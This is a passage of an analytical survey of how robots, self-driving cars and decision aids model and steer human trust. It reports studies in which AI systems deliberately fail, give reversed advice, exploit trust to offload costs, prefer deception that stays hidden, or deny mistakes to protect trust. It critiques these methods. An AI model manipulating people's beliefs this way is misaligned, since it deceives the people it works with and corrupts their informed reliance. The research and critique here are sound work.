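At the bottles' lower value, the robot gives up 0.9 points by fumbling three of them, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention at the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original value, it would give up 3 points, and the chance would have to rise by about 38 percentage points.

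The robot that maximised trust alone scored worse than the one that maximised the team's result, but the difference was small (effect size 0.1).

Chen and colleagues defend deliberate failure by arguing that their arm cannot speak and that people may ignore a spoken warning anyway. They cite Tesla drivers who take their hands off the wheel, despite being told not to, because the car has driven well for thousands of miles. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists more honest ways to reduce overtrust than staged failure, including movements that show what a robot can't do and practice sessions in which users meet its limits. For instance, an arm could try and visibly fail to lift a plastic cup shaped like the glass, which would lower trust specifically in its ability to lift the glass.

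*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a robot passes a person a spatula, an egg whisk, scissors and a knife. If the person doesn't intervene during the first two handovers, the robot deliberately passes the scissors the wrong way round so that the person is warier when it passes the knife. For safety, participants did not physically interact with the robot. The researchers suggest trying verbal communication instead of deliberate failure.

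### Partners with different goals

Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot want the same result. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, drop this assumption. They also use "trust" more narrowly, to mean that a person doesn't suspect the robot's actions are meant to influence anyone.

In the main example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at once. At the end, each earns a point for every plate on the table. Carrying $u$ plates in a turn subtracts $\theta u^2$ from the carrier's score, where $\theta$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's $\theta$.

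If the person did know it, the robot would carry all four plates, earning $4 - 0.2 \times (4+4) = 2.4$, and the person would earn 4. But the robot can do better by carrying one plate and stopping. A robot that finds one plate worth carrying but not two must have a $\theta$ above one third, so a trusting person concludes that plates are a burden to it and carries two themselves. With three plates on the table, the robot earns $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$ and the person earns $3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 2$, half of what they would have earned had they known.

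Suspicion only sometimes keeps a person from being misled. Someone who already has good reason to think that carrying takes the robot little effort won't be fooled, so the robot's best plan is to carry everything. But if the person starts with no idea how much effort carrying takes the robot, one plate is enough to mislead them, even if they know the robot may be acting to influence them.

Exploiting trust can also leave both sides better off. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it put little weight on reaching the goal, so the person took over. Both scored better on their objectives than under the other strategies the researchers tried. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's behaviour, pulling the wrong way could leave the robot worse off than an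 ordinary strategy would.

Ten volunteers then balanced a virtual pendulum with a robot whose goals were to keep it upright and to keep the person involved. One version always helped, while the other began by tipping the pendulum over. With the second version, people worked harder and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood both versions about equally well. But their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the first version and 3.45 for the second, even though both had that goal. The researchers programmed the tipping by hand, so the study shows that people can be misled in this way but doesn't show that a planner would discover the trick. They see a use for this approach in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do.

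A recent driving controller tries to limit the damage to trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, consider a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. A driver who learns that the car always gives way may stop letting it in. Earlier controllers, including some that Losey worked on, prevented this by making the car unpredictable, at the expense of trust. The new controller minimises a weighted cost:

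$$C_{\text{belief}} = \beta\,C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

The influence term penalises the car when the driver comes to see it as easy to exploit, and the trust term penalises erratic driving. The weight $\beta$ runs from 0, for trust alone, to 1, for influence alone. In a user study, people trusted this controller significantly more than controllers built only for influence, and it performed comparably on the task. Because the trust term rewards predictable driving rather than trust itself, the car can't satisfy it by seeming better than it is, but the influence term still gives the car a reason to control what the driver believes.

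### Advice to a person who may do the opposite

In a 2021 simulation by Guo and colleagues, a search robot shares its human partner's goal but can only give advice. The pair search 15 sites. At each one, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether to wear protective gear, and the person decides. Putting on the gear takes time, but a person without it is injured if there is a threat. The mission score starts at zero. With the paper's weights, each site subtracts between 6 points, for no threat and no gear, and 110 points, for a threat met without gear.

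The robot treats trust as a random number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on that range:

$$t \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

$\alpha$ stands for the person's good experiences with the robot and $\beta$ for the bad ones. Advice that turns out right adds 10 to $\alpha$, and advice that turns out wrong adds 20 to $\beta$, since failures affect trust more than successes do. If $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 100$, expected trust is $50/150 = 0.33$. One correct piece of advice raises it to $60/160 = 0.375$, and one wrong piece lowers it to $50/170 = 0.29$.

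In both of the paper's models of behaviour, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their expected trust. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice uses their own judgement, based on reports they received before the mission. In the reverse psychology model, a person who doesn't follow it does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

A robot can use reverse psychology when a partner who distrusts it does the opposite of what it recommends. If trust is 0.22 and the robot's plan requires the partner to wear gear, recommending gear works only 22 per cent of the time, but recommending against it works 78 per cent of the time. Such advice usually looks wrong afterwards, which lowers trust further and makes reverse psychology more reliable next time. When trust is near 0.5, the robot does better by lowering it than by raising it, because a failure changes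 trust faster than a success does. The mission depends on trust, so the robot has an incentive to control it even though the reward does not include trust.

To counter this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the mission reward $R_m$ at each site $k$:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\text{trust gained})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the robot gains trust and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda(k) = 80/(1+e^{0.5k})$ starts at about 30 points and falls to about half a point by the tenth site.

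These are the average results over 10,000 simulated missions per setting, for an accurate robot whose partner started with a trust of 0.33:

| Robot's model of the person | Person's actual behaviour | Mission reward only: score, final trust | With trust bonus: score, final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
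| Uses own judgement | Does the opposite | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |

In the top row, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and lowered the mission score by 65 points. By a rough calculation, it removed only about half of the reversed advice for this partner, who was distrustful from the start. Even with exact information about the danger at each site, a robot gives right advice only about three times in four, because whether a threat is present is partly chance. Over 15 sites, that makes about 11 right recommendations and a final trust of 0.48, as in the bottom two rows. A final trust of 0.22 corresponds to about 4 right recommendations, the number expected from a robot that always reversed its advice, and 0.35 corresponds to about 8.

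With a partner whose trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the robot's score only slightly, from −798 to −801, and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. Without the bonus, the robot scored better with a distrustful partner (−768) than with a trusting one (−798).

The bonus also helped in the second row, where the robot wrongly expected its partner to do the opposite of what it advised. It improved the score by 46 points, because reversed advice is useless to someone who ignores it. A designer could get a similar benefit by changing the robot's model of the person. With the mission reward alone, a robot that expects people to use their own judgement scores 98 points more than one that expects them to do the opposite if they do use their own judgement, and 110 points fewer if they do the opposite. Expecting the opposite would give the better average only if more than about 47 per cent of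 distrustful partners behaved that way. Guo and colleagues cite reports of reverse psychology between people, but they do not measure how often people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

Under the disuse model, high trust was valuable to the accurate robot's planner because the robot's scan was better than the partner's information. When the researchers reversed this, so that the planner treated the earlier reports as more reliable than the scan, low trust became more valuable. This makes sense, since people should rely less on a robot whose information is worse than theirs.

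### Paying for changes in trust

The 2021 bonus has a weight that someone has to choose by hand, and a poor choice could cost the mission a great deal. The reward that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, limits that cost. Engineers call the score $\Phi$ a potential. Over three rounds, all but the first and last potentials cancel:

$$(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_4 - \Phi_3) = \gamma^3\Phi_4 - \Phi_1$$

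For a mission of $N$ rounds, the total under a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$V'(\pi) = V(\pi) + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \Phi(s_1)$$

where $V$ is the expected task reward and $V'$ includes the payments for trust. The last term is the same for every policy. The robot will therefore give up task reward only if it gains at least as much from a higher final potential. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task alone and $\pi'$ is the best policy with the payments, then

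$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi') \le \gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big)$$

A designer who will accept a loss of at most $\epsilon$ points chooses a potential for which the right-hand side cannot exceed $\epsilon$. Guo and colleagues used $\Phi = c\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the Beta model's count of good experiences and the constant $c$ depends on $\epsilon$. They simulated a person who does the opposite of what the robot advises when distrustful. The first site had little danger, so the honest advice was to go without gear. With $\epsilon = 0$, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With $\epsilon = 30$ it gave honest advice at more levels of trust, and with $\epsilon = 300$ at most of them. The loss stayed within $\epsilon$ each time.

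The guarantee has a drawback, because the added rewards can influence the robot only through the final potential. If $\Phi$ stays fixed while the mission gets longer, $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the effect on behaviour. In an infinitely long mission, the robot would lose no task reward, but the added rewards would not make it any more honest. The paper's constant $c$ contains the factor $\gamma^{-N}$, which cancels this shrinkage.

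The sum also doesn't account for how the robot reached the final level of trust. In the Beta model, ten right recommendations and five wrong ones leave the same trust in any order. A robot can therefore mislead its partner whenever that helps the mission most, as long as the final counts are the same. People do seem to care about the order, since Chen and colleagues found that an early success raised trust more than a late one.

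The version with a target $t^*$ needs particular care. Guo and colleagues require the payment to be negative whenever trust moves away from the target, and zero or positive otherwise. An obvious potential is $\Phi = -|t - t^*|$, but it doesn't meet this condition. Suppose trust is 0.30 away from the target and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Distance from the target after the round | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | $0.9 \times (-0.29) + 0.30 = +0.039$ |
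| 0.30 | $0.9 \times (-0.30) + 0.30 = +0.030$ |
| 0.31 | $0.9 \times (-0.31) + 0.30 = +0.021$ |

The robot earns 0.021 even though trust has moved further from the target. Moving closer still earns more, so the reward ranks the actions correctly, but an engineer who looked only for positive rewards would wrongly conclude that trust was approaching the target. The incentive to reach the target is also weak. Over 15 rounds, finishing 0.30 away from it instead of exactly on it reduces the reward by only $0.9^{15} \times 0.30$, or about 0.06.

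Discounting also helps to explain a result that Guo and colleagues found intriguing. With a large $\epsilon$, the total reward including the trust payments was higher for missions that began with low trust. They suggest that low-trust states offer more room to earn the payments. With the linear potential, right advice raises $\alpha$ by $w^s$ and earns

$$c\,\big(\gamma(\alpha + w^s) - \alpha\big) = c\,(0.9\,w^s - 0.1\,\alpha)$$

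If $w^s$ is 10, as in the 2021 simulation, the reward is $8c$ when $\alpha$ is 10, $4c$ when it is 50 and $-c$ when it is 100. The robot therefore earns more for gaining trust when trust starts low, and it can lose points for adding another good experience when its partner has already had many. Right advice always earns $9c$ more than wrong advice in the same round, so the robot is not rewarded for lowering trust during a mission. But because the reward depends on $\alpha$, the total is a poor way to compare missions with different partners.

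Guo and colleagues give no rule for choosing $t^*$, a problem that designers of driving systems and decision aids also face.

### Deception that leaves no trace

In the search missions, the person always finds out whether the advice was right. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) describes a simulated game in which the person often doesn't find out. The name stands for a trust-aware robot policy with theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about what others believe. The game is a version of Cheat, in which players try to get rid of their cards by putting them face down, and may lie about what they are. The robot advises a partner whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. It knows which cards the opponent has played, but the partner doesn't know that the robot has this information.

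An accusation turns the cards face up, so the partner sees whether the robot was right. Without an accusation, the cards stay hidden and trust does not change. The risk of using reverse psychology therefore depends on whether the opponent is cheating. If the opponent is cheating, the robot can advise a distrustful partner not to accuse, expecting the partner to do the opposite. The partner then accuses and sees from the cards that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot can advise an accusation, and the partner declines and does not find out that the advice was bad.

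Yu and colleagues trained three policies on 8,000 simulated games. One earned reward only for the team's cards, one also earned reward for trust at all times, and ToP-ToM earned the extra reward only when estimated trust was below 0.5. (One sentence in the paper has this condition the wrong way round, but the formula and the results agree.) They then counted how often each policy successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner:

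| Policy | Opponent cheating, deception exposed | Opponent honest, deception hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result only | 3,484 | 454 | 3,938 |
| Trust reward at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 2,885 |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 | 1,660 |

ToP-ToM cut total deception by more than half, but it used hidden deception about three times as often as the team-only policy, which had no trust reward. Hidden deception made up 12 per cent of the total under the team-only policy and 88 per cent under ToP-ToM. The counts are not adjusted for how many chances each policy had to deceive. Still, a shift toward hidden deception is expected, because the reward penalises a loss of trust and hidden deception causes none.

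Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance, and describe hidden reverse psychology as the best policy because it helps the team without harming trust. Anyone who counts covert influence as manipulation would see this as a warning about trust rewards in general. In the experiment, which had no human participants, distrustful partners also did worse with ToP-ToM than with random advice, making the right call 42 per cent of the time rather than 53 per cent. Trusting partners made the right call 72 per cent of the time with ToP-ToM.

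### Tests with people

The University of Michigan group behind the search robot then studied human partners. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, analysed 45 people who each searched 100 virtual houses with advice from a drone. The drone's planner included a trust bonus and was designed on the assumption that people would do the opposite of advice they didn't trust. Trust usually rose when the advice turned out well and fell when it didn't, much as the Beta model predicts. The experiment had no version without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made the drone's advice more honest.

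People also varied too much for a single model to describe. Some people's trust followed the predicted pattern, some people's swung sharply, and some people's stayed low throughout. Bhat and colleagues call this last group disbelievers. Four participants in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which introduced the Beta model, also reported very low trust almost the whole time. With such people, a robot rewarded for gaining trust gets little reward for honest work.

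Later experiments replaced reverse psychology with a form of the disuse model. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments with 54 people in total. One version of the robot learned how each person weighed safety against speed and adopted the same priorities. When the robot started without good information about people's priorities, adapting to them raised trust and made participants think the team performed better, although its objective performance stayed the same. It is reasonable to trust advice that fits one's own priorities, but the result also shows that a robot can gain trust without improving the team's measured performance.

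Good advice can fail to earn trust. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a very cautious robot worked with an equally cautious person, and trust still ended up low. The robot chose its advice by the expected outcome, but the person judged it by the actual outcome. For example, if one house in five holds a gunman, a cautious person may be right to use protection every time, but it will seem unnecessary afterwards in four houses out of five. Rewarding the robot for trust would push it towards advice that usually looks good afterwards, even when both partners would prefer the safer choice.

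In the Guo simulations, trust changes only when advice turns out right or wrong. The 2021 bonus in practice rewards correct advice, and the linear potential of 2023 rewards the number of correct recommendations, so the robot cannot earn either reward through charm or excuses. Robots that can talk have other ways to affect trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses data from 16 people to compare what a delivery robot can say after a failure, and finds that denial was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust. If such a robot were rewarded for its partner's trust, denying its mistakes could earn it the most reward.

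## Cars and decision aids that try to hold trust at the right level

Researchers who work on cars and decision aids usually try to match people's trust in a system to its reliability. But a car can be reliable on one road and unreliable on the next, and a driver can reach the right level of trust by luck.

### What makes trust appropriate

Lee and See judged trust by three properties. Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, rather than to the system as a whole.

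Suppose a car handles 99 per cent of motorway merges and 81 per cent of city junctions without help (the numbers are invented). A driver who meets equal numbers of each, and expects the car to handle 90 per cent of both, is calibrated on average, but their trust isn't specific. They watch the car more closely than they need to on the motorway and not closely enough at junctions, where it fails almost one time in five.

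Too little trust leads to disuse, in which people overrule a capable system or leave it switched off. Too much leads to misuse, in which they rely on it for things it can't do. Kraus (2019) points out in *The More You Know* that an overtrusting driver also endangers other people.

Trusting a car too much and trusting it too little rarely do equal harm. Failing to take over from a car that won't stop can kill someone, while taking over unnecessarily wastes only a moment's effort. How much a driver should rely on the car therefore depends on the stakes as well as the car's record.

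### Four candidates for the right level

The most common target is for trust to equal measured reliability. If a robot's advice is right 70 per cent of the time, people should expect it to be right 70 per cent of the time. This is a good standard for a belief, but it doesn't determine how often people should follow the advice.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had people search buildings in a computer game with advice from a robot of exactly this reliability. Half the buildings held gunmen. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, or 23 if there were gunmen, because the player was injured. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30 per cent chance that it has missed the gunmen, so the expected time in light armour is

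$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9 \text{ seconds}$$

A player with no other information should therefore always wear heavy armour, even when the robot recommends light armour. Someone who always follows the robot spends 8 seconds per building on average, and someone who always wears heavy armour spends 7. Light armour is worth the risk only when the chance of gunmen is below 20 per cent.

This suggests a second target, the level of reliance that gives the person and program the best joint result. When all mistakes are equally bad, that means the highest joint accuracy. The right level depends on the person as well as the program, since an expert should overrule the same program more often than a novice should. This target is the most useful one for behaviour, but it ignores people's reasons, so someone who follows a very good program blindly could score as well as someone who understands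 it.

Alon Jacovi and colleagues argued in 2021 that the cause of trust matters too. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An experimenter can test for this by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether trust changes with it. A driver might trust a car to exactly the right degree, but only because it has a soothing voice. That trust isn't warranted, because it would stay the same if a software update made the car worse. The same goes for a user who trusts a chatbot because it flatters them.

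The fourth candidate is the level that the operator or vendor prefers. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose a system for emergency teams that would use sensors to infer an operator's stress, workload and mood, estimate trust from them, and adjust its explanations to match. They name calibration as an aim, but their ultimate goal is to increase trust and reduce mental workload. When the AI performs badly, they suggest, among other things, giving "reassuring explanations to recover trust", even though the AI may deserve less trust at that moment.

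An operator can have good reasons to aim for a level of trust that doesn't match the system's accuracy. A hospital might want doctors to be more sceptical of a diagnostic program than its accuracy warrants, so that they keep up their own skills. But a company that sells such a program gains when people use it more, and if it sets the target in private, its customers can't tell whether it chose the target for their benefit or to increase use.

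Reliability makes sense as the target for what people believe about a system, and the best joint result makes sense as the target for what they do with it. Neither target limits how the system may bring people to the right level of trust, so a designer also needs something like Jacovi's condition.

### A car that highlights other road users

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) used reliability as their target. A car with Level 2 automation steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. Their controller only switches augmented-reality boxes on or off in the driver's view, red around vehicles and blue around pedestrians, and doesn't affect the driving.

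It isn't practical to keep asking drivers how much they trust the car, so the controller infers trust from whether they take over. It infers their mental workload from where they look, 25 times a second. It treats trust and workload as each either low or high and, like the table-clearing arm, plans with a POMDP.

Akash and colleagues had sixteen people aged 18 to 30 each make eight drives in a simulator, and ten of them produced eye-tracking data good enough to fit the model. The "automation" was a recording of a researcher's driving. They measured its reliability by where the car stopped at a junction. Stopping more than 15 metres before the line counted as high reliability, and stopping within 5 metres of the line or crossing it counted as low. They acknowledge that this is close to a measure of how aggressively the car drives.

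In the fitted model, drivers with low trust never rely on the car and drivers with high trust almost always do. "Trust" is therefore little more than another name for reliance here. The reward depends on trust and reliability together:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The planner assumes that all three levels of reliability are equally likely. If a driver's trust is always high, the controller's average reward is $(-1+0+1)/3 = 0$, and it is also 0 if trust is always low. If trust follows reliability, the average is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$, so the controller is rewarded for what Lee and See call resolution.

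The controller also optimises for only the next few seconds. A reward one second away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward five seconds away counts less than 1 per cent as much. The controller therefore has almost no incentive to shape a driver's trust over a whole journey, whether by teaching the driver the car's limits or by misleading them.

The computed policy always shows the boxes when reliability is low. When reliability is high and there are no pedestrians, it shows them only if the driver's workload is low. When there are pedestrians, it can show them even to a driver under high workload.

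The rule for low reliability fits the reward poorly, because in the model the boxes keep trust high even when the car is unreliable, and the reward penalises that. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes let drivers make an informed decision. That is a good reason to show them, but the reward doesn't measure whether decisions are informed. The boxes also mark every visible car and pedestrian regardless of how the driver's own car is performing, so they give the driver no evidence about whether it will stop in time.

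Akash and colleagues did not test the policy on drivers. Azevedo-Sa (2020) reports results for a more direct method, intended for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but may require the driver to take over. The system identifies drivers who trust it too much or too little and changes its communication style to warn or encourage them. Trust fell among the overtrusting drivers and rose among the undertrusting ones, and the average period of miscalibration shortened by about 40 per cent. This shows that such messages can move trust towards a target, but not that they make people drive more safely.

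### Decision aids that choose what to show

In the armour game, the robot could show its recommendation alone, add a bar with its sensor reading, or also add seven thermal images from inside the building. Data from 196 players showed that adding the images was usually the most likely of the three options to turn high trust into low trust, because players could see for themselves when the robot was wrong. Rewarding the robot for trust would therefore have given it an incentive to hide the images. When the robot's last advice had been right and it now recommended light armour, showing the recommendation alone was the best way to keep trust high, even though a player with no other information should ignore a recommendation of light armour.

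Akash and colleagues instead rewarded theirs for the player's decisions and speed:

$$R = \zeta R_{\text{decision}} + (1-\zeta) R_{\text{time}}$$

With the weight $\zeta$ at 0.5, the best policy never showed the images, because people took too long to study them. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when trust was very high, to stop players from accepting bad advice. In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive policies fell between always showing the images and always showing the recommendation alone on both measures, so adapting to trust let the designers trade accuracy against speed.

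*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, which treats trust as reliance, describes a decision aid built on a contextual bandit, a learning program that sees a description of each case, picks an option and learns from the resulting reward. In this system, the description includes the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. The program estimates the best answer, and an indicator marks each opinion as one to trust if it agrees with that estimate. Miscalibration over a series of decisions is

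$$T = \left|\sum_t R(o_t^*) - \sum_t r(o_t)\right|$$

where $R(o_t^*)$ is the reward for the best possible answer in case $t$ and $r(o_t)$ is the reward for the team's actual answer.

The researchers ran the program on records from three earlier experiments. In one of these, 21 endoscopists judged growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first alone and then with an AI's opinion. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a perfect score over the 8,619 diagnoses was 8,619:

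| Source of the diagnosis | Points | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 | 80% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 87% |
| Endoscopists with AI | 5,979 | 85% |
| Bandit using a neural network | 7,858 | 96% |
| Bandit using a decision tree | 4,380 | 75% |

The endoscopists with AI were $8{,}619 - 5{,}979 = 2{,}640$ points from perfect calibration, and the neural network cut this gap to 761. But accepting everything the AI suggested would also have narrowed the gap, to 2,316. Because the measure gives blind acceptance a better score than the endoscopists' own judgement, it is really measuring performance, and *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* describes it as performance-based.

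In another experiment, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The program saw 22 facts about each case. In one condition it was 94 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent for the AI, so the program was probably learning to predict dates as well as whom to trust. Results also depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. The decision tree did worse than unaided endoscopists, but it was the best of the three algorithms at predicting whether released defendants would break the terms of their release.

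No participant in these experiments saw the indicator. If they had, they would also have needed to judge how much to trust it, and the program would have needed quick, accurate feedback on each outcome to keep learning.

### Repairing and dampening trust

In 2020, Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed a theory of how robots and people could keep trust calibrated over a long partnership. In their theory, helpful acts add to a running balance of goodwill, which they call relationship equity, and harmful acts reduce it. After a failure, a robot can try to repair trust, for instance with an apology, a denial or a promise to do better. When people trust the robot too much, it can lower their trust, for instance by warning them about its limits.

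A reward for bringing trust to the right level scores an honest apology and a false denial equally if they have the same effect on trust. Dampening, which lowers excessive trust, has the same problem, but people tend to judge it more leniently because it looks like caution. A true warning that the car handles the next junction badly is honest and makes the driver's trust more specific. An invented fault that scares a complacent driver into being attentive is deceptive, even if it brings their trust to the right level. It also misleads them about where the car fails, and if they discover the trick, they may ignore the next real warning.

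Messages that are true but selective are a harder case. Suppose a car is trained to mention its successes to nervous drivers and its failures to confident ones. Every message is accurate, yet two drivers on the same road would hear different facts because the training aims to raise one driver's trust and lower the other's. A defender could compare the car to a driving instructor who encourages timid pupils and cautions bold ones. The comparison seems right, except that pupils know what the instructor is trying to do.

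A designer can therefore ask whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. A driver who knows the car warns people when they seem inattentive still has reason to heed the warning. The table-clearing arm that fumbled bottles on purpose fails this test, because someone who knew the failures were staged would have no reason to trust it less. The test rules out methods that depend on concealment, but passing it doesn't prove that a message is harmless, since people can give in to pressure they recognise.

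### Problems with aiming at a level

A single number for trust hides differences between tasks. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) gives the example of a driver who trusts a car less on city streets than on freeways, and so may prefer a longer route by freeway. If the designer sets the target for trust from the car's average reliability, a controller could reassure this driver about city streets, where their doubts may be justified. Estimating trust and reliability separately for each kind of road could help, but it takes far more data. Akash and colleagues had data from only ten people for their driving model, and assumed that one set of parameters fit everyone.

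Questionnaires and behaviour can also give different results on whether trust has reached the target. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared drivers who began with too much trust and those who began with too little, at system accuracies of 70, 80 and 95 per cent. In both groups, drivers' reported trust soon matched the system's accuracy, but those who began with too much trust still agreed with the system more often. A controller that relied on questionnaires would have stopped adjusting trust too early. Behaviour is the better guide for safety, though a driver may take over because of distrust, boredom or a wish to drive.

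A car's reliability depends on how it is used. The invented car that handles 99 per cent of motorway merges will have an excellent record with a driver who uses it only on motorways. If that record persuades the driver to use it in town, its overall reliability falls. Measuring reliability separately for each setting solves this problem. It doesn't solve a related problem in Level 2 cars, where the driver is part of the safety system and a low accident rate depends on the driver's attention as well as the car. If the car uses its record to raise the driver's trust and the driver then pays less attention, the record no longer reflects the risk.

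Finally, a person can reach the right level of trust for bad reasons, such as the car's soothing voice. A driver who relies on the car at the right times is safe whatever the reason, but only while conditions stay the same. When the car gets worse, trust based on its voice won't fall, and the driver will be slow to notice the change.

### Supplying evidence and letting trust follow

Many of these problems arise because the system tries to control trust. It could instead give people good evidence about when it is likely to be right, and leave the level of trust to them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested how well this works with 272 people who guessed whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time:

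| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Telling people the true average made them follow the AI more often, but they did not score significantly better than people with no AI. Evidence about each case did improve scores significantly. The gain was only one or two extra correct answers out of 40, but it lifted people above the 80 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

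The evidence also misled people when it was wrong. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with misleadingly high confidence or accuracy figures. People shown the figures were more likely to accept those mistakes than people shown only the answer, and less likely to accept the mistakes that came with low figures. Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI.

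People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they get enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Each person then said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were in fact equally common, so the only way to do well over the 50 rounds was to learn what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in all four groups:

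| The AI's stated confidence | Correct in rounds 1–10 | Correct in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence $c$ into the chance $v$ that the person gives it of being right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

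Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ treats the AI's confidence as its chance of being right. In the group whose AI was overconfident, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. A typical person in this group would have read a confidence of 60 per cent as about a 70 per cent chance of being right at the start, and about a 30 per cent chance by the end.

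Reversed confidence scores were much harder to correct for. In the group that saw them, 44 per cent of people were still at or below 60 per cent accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the scores instead of treating high scores as low and low scores as high.

The results support giving users evidence, but also point to a danger in systems that adapt to each user. People learned to correct for the AI's stated confidence because it was wrong in the same way throughout. A controller that raised its stated confidence for doubtful users and lowered it for trusting ones would keep changing the relation between confidence and accuracy that users were trying to learn.

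A designer can reward accurate evidence without including trust in the reward at all. Let $y$ be 1 if an answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. A standard rule for scoring the stated confidence is

$$r = -(c-y)^2$$

If the answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, stating 80 per cent earns −0.16 on average and stating 95 per cent earns −0.18, so overstating confidence lowers the average reward. As long as the person's reaction doesn't affect whether the answer is right, no causal path runs from the stated confidence through their trust to the reward, and the system has no control incentive on that trust. The designer should use this reward only for the confidence score and not for the answers. Otherwise the system could earn a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

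A designer can still influence people by choosing what to show them, as with the hidden thermal images, so the designer also has to fix in advance what evidence users will get. Even honest evidence is hard to learn from without feedback. Players in the dot experiment found out after every round whether the AI was right, but a driver who brakes at a junction never learns whether the car would have stopped.

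## Social media feeds ranked by reactions and stated satisfaction

Social media companies rank posts mainly by the reactions they expect from each user. Some of those reactions, such as an angry emoji, are signs of a feeling, so the ranking can favour posts that provoke that feeling, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### How predicted reactions become a ranking

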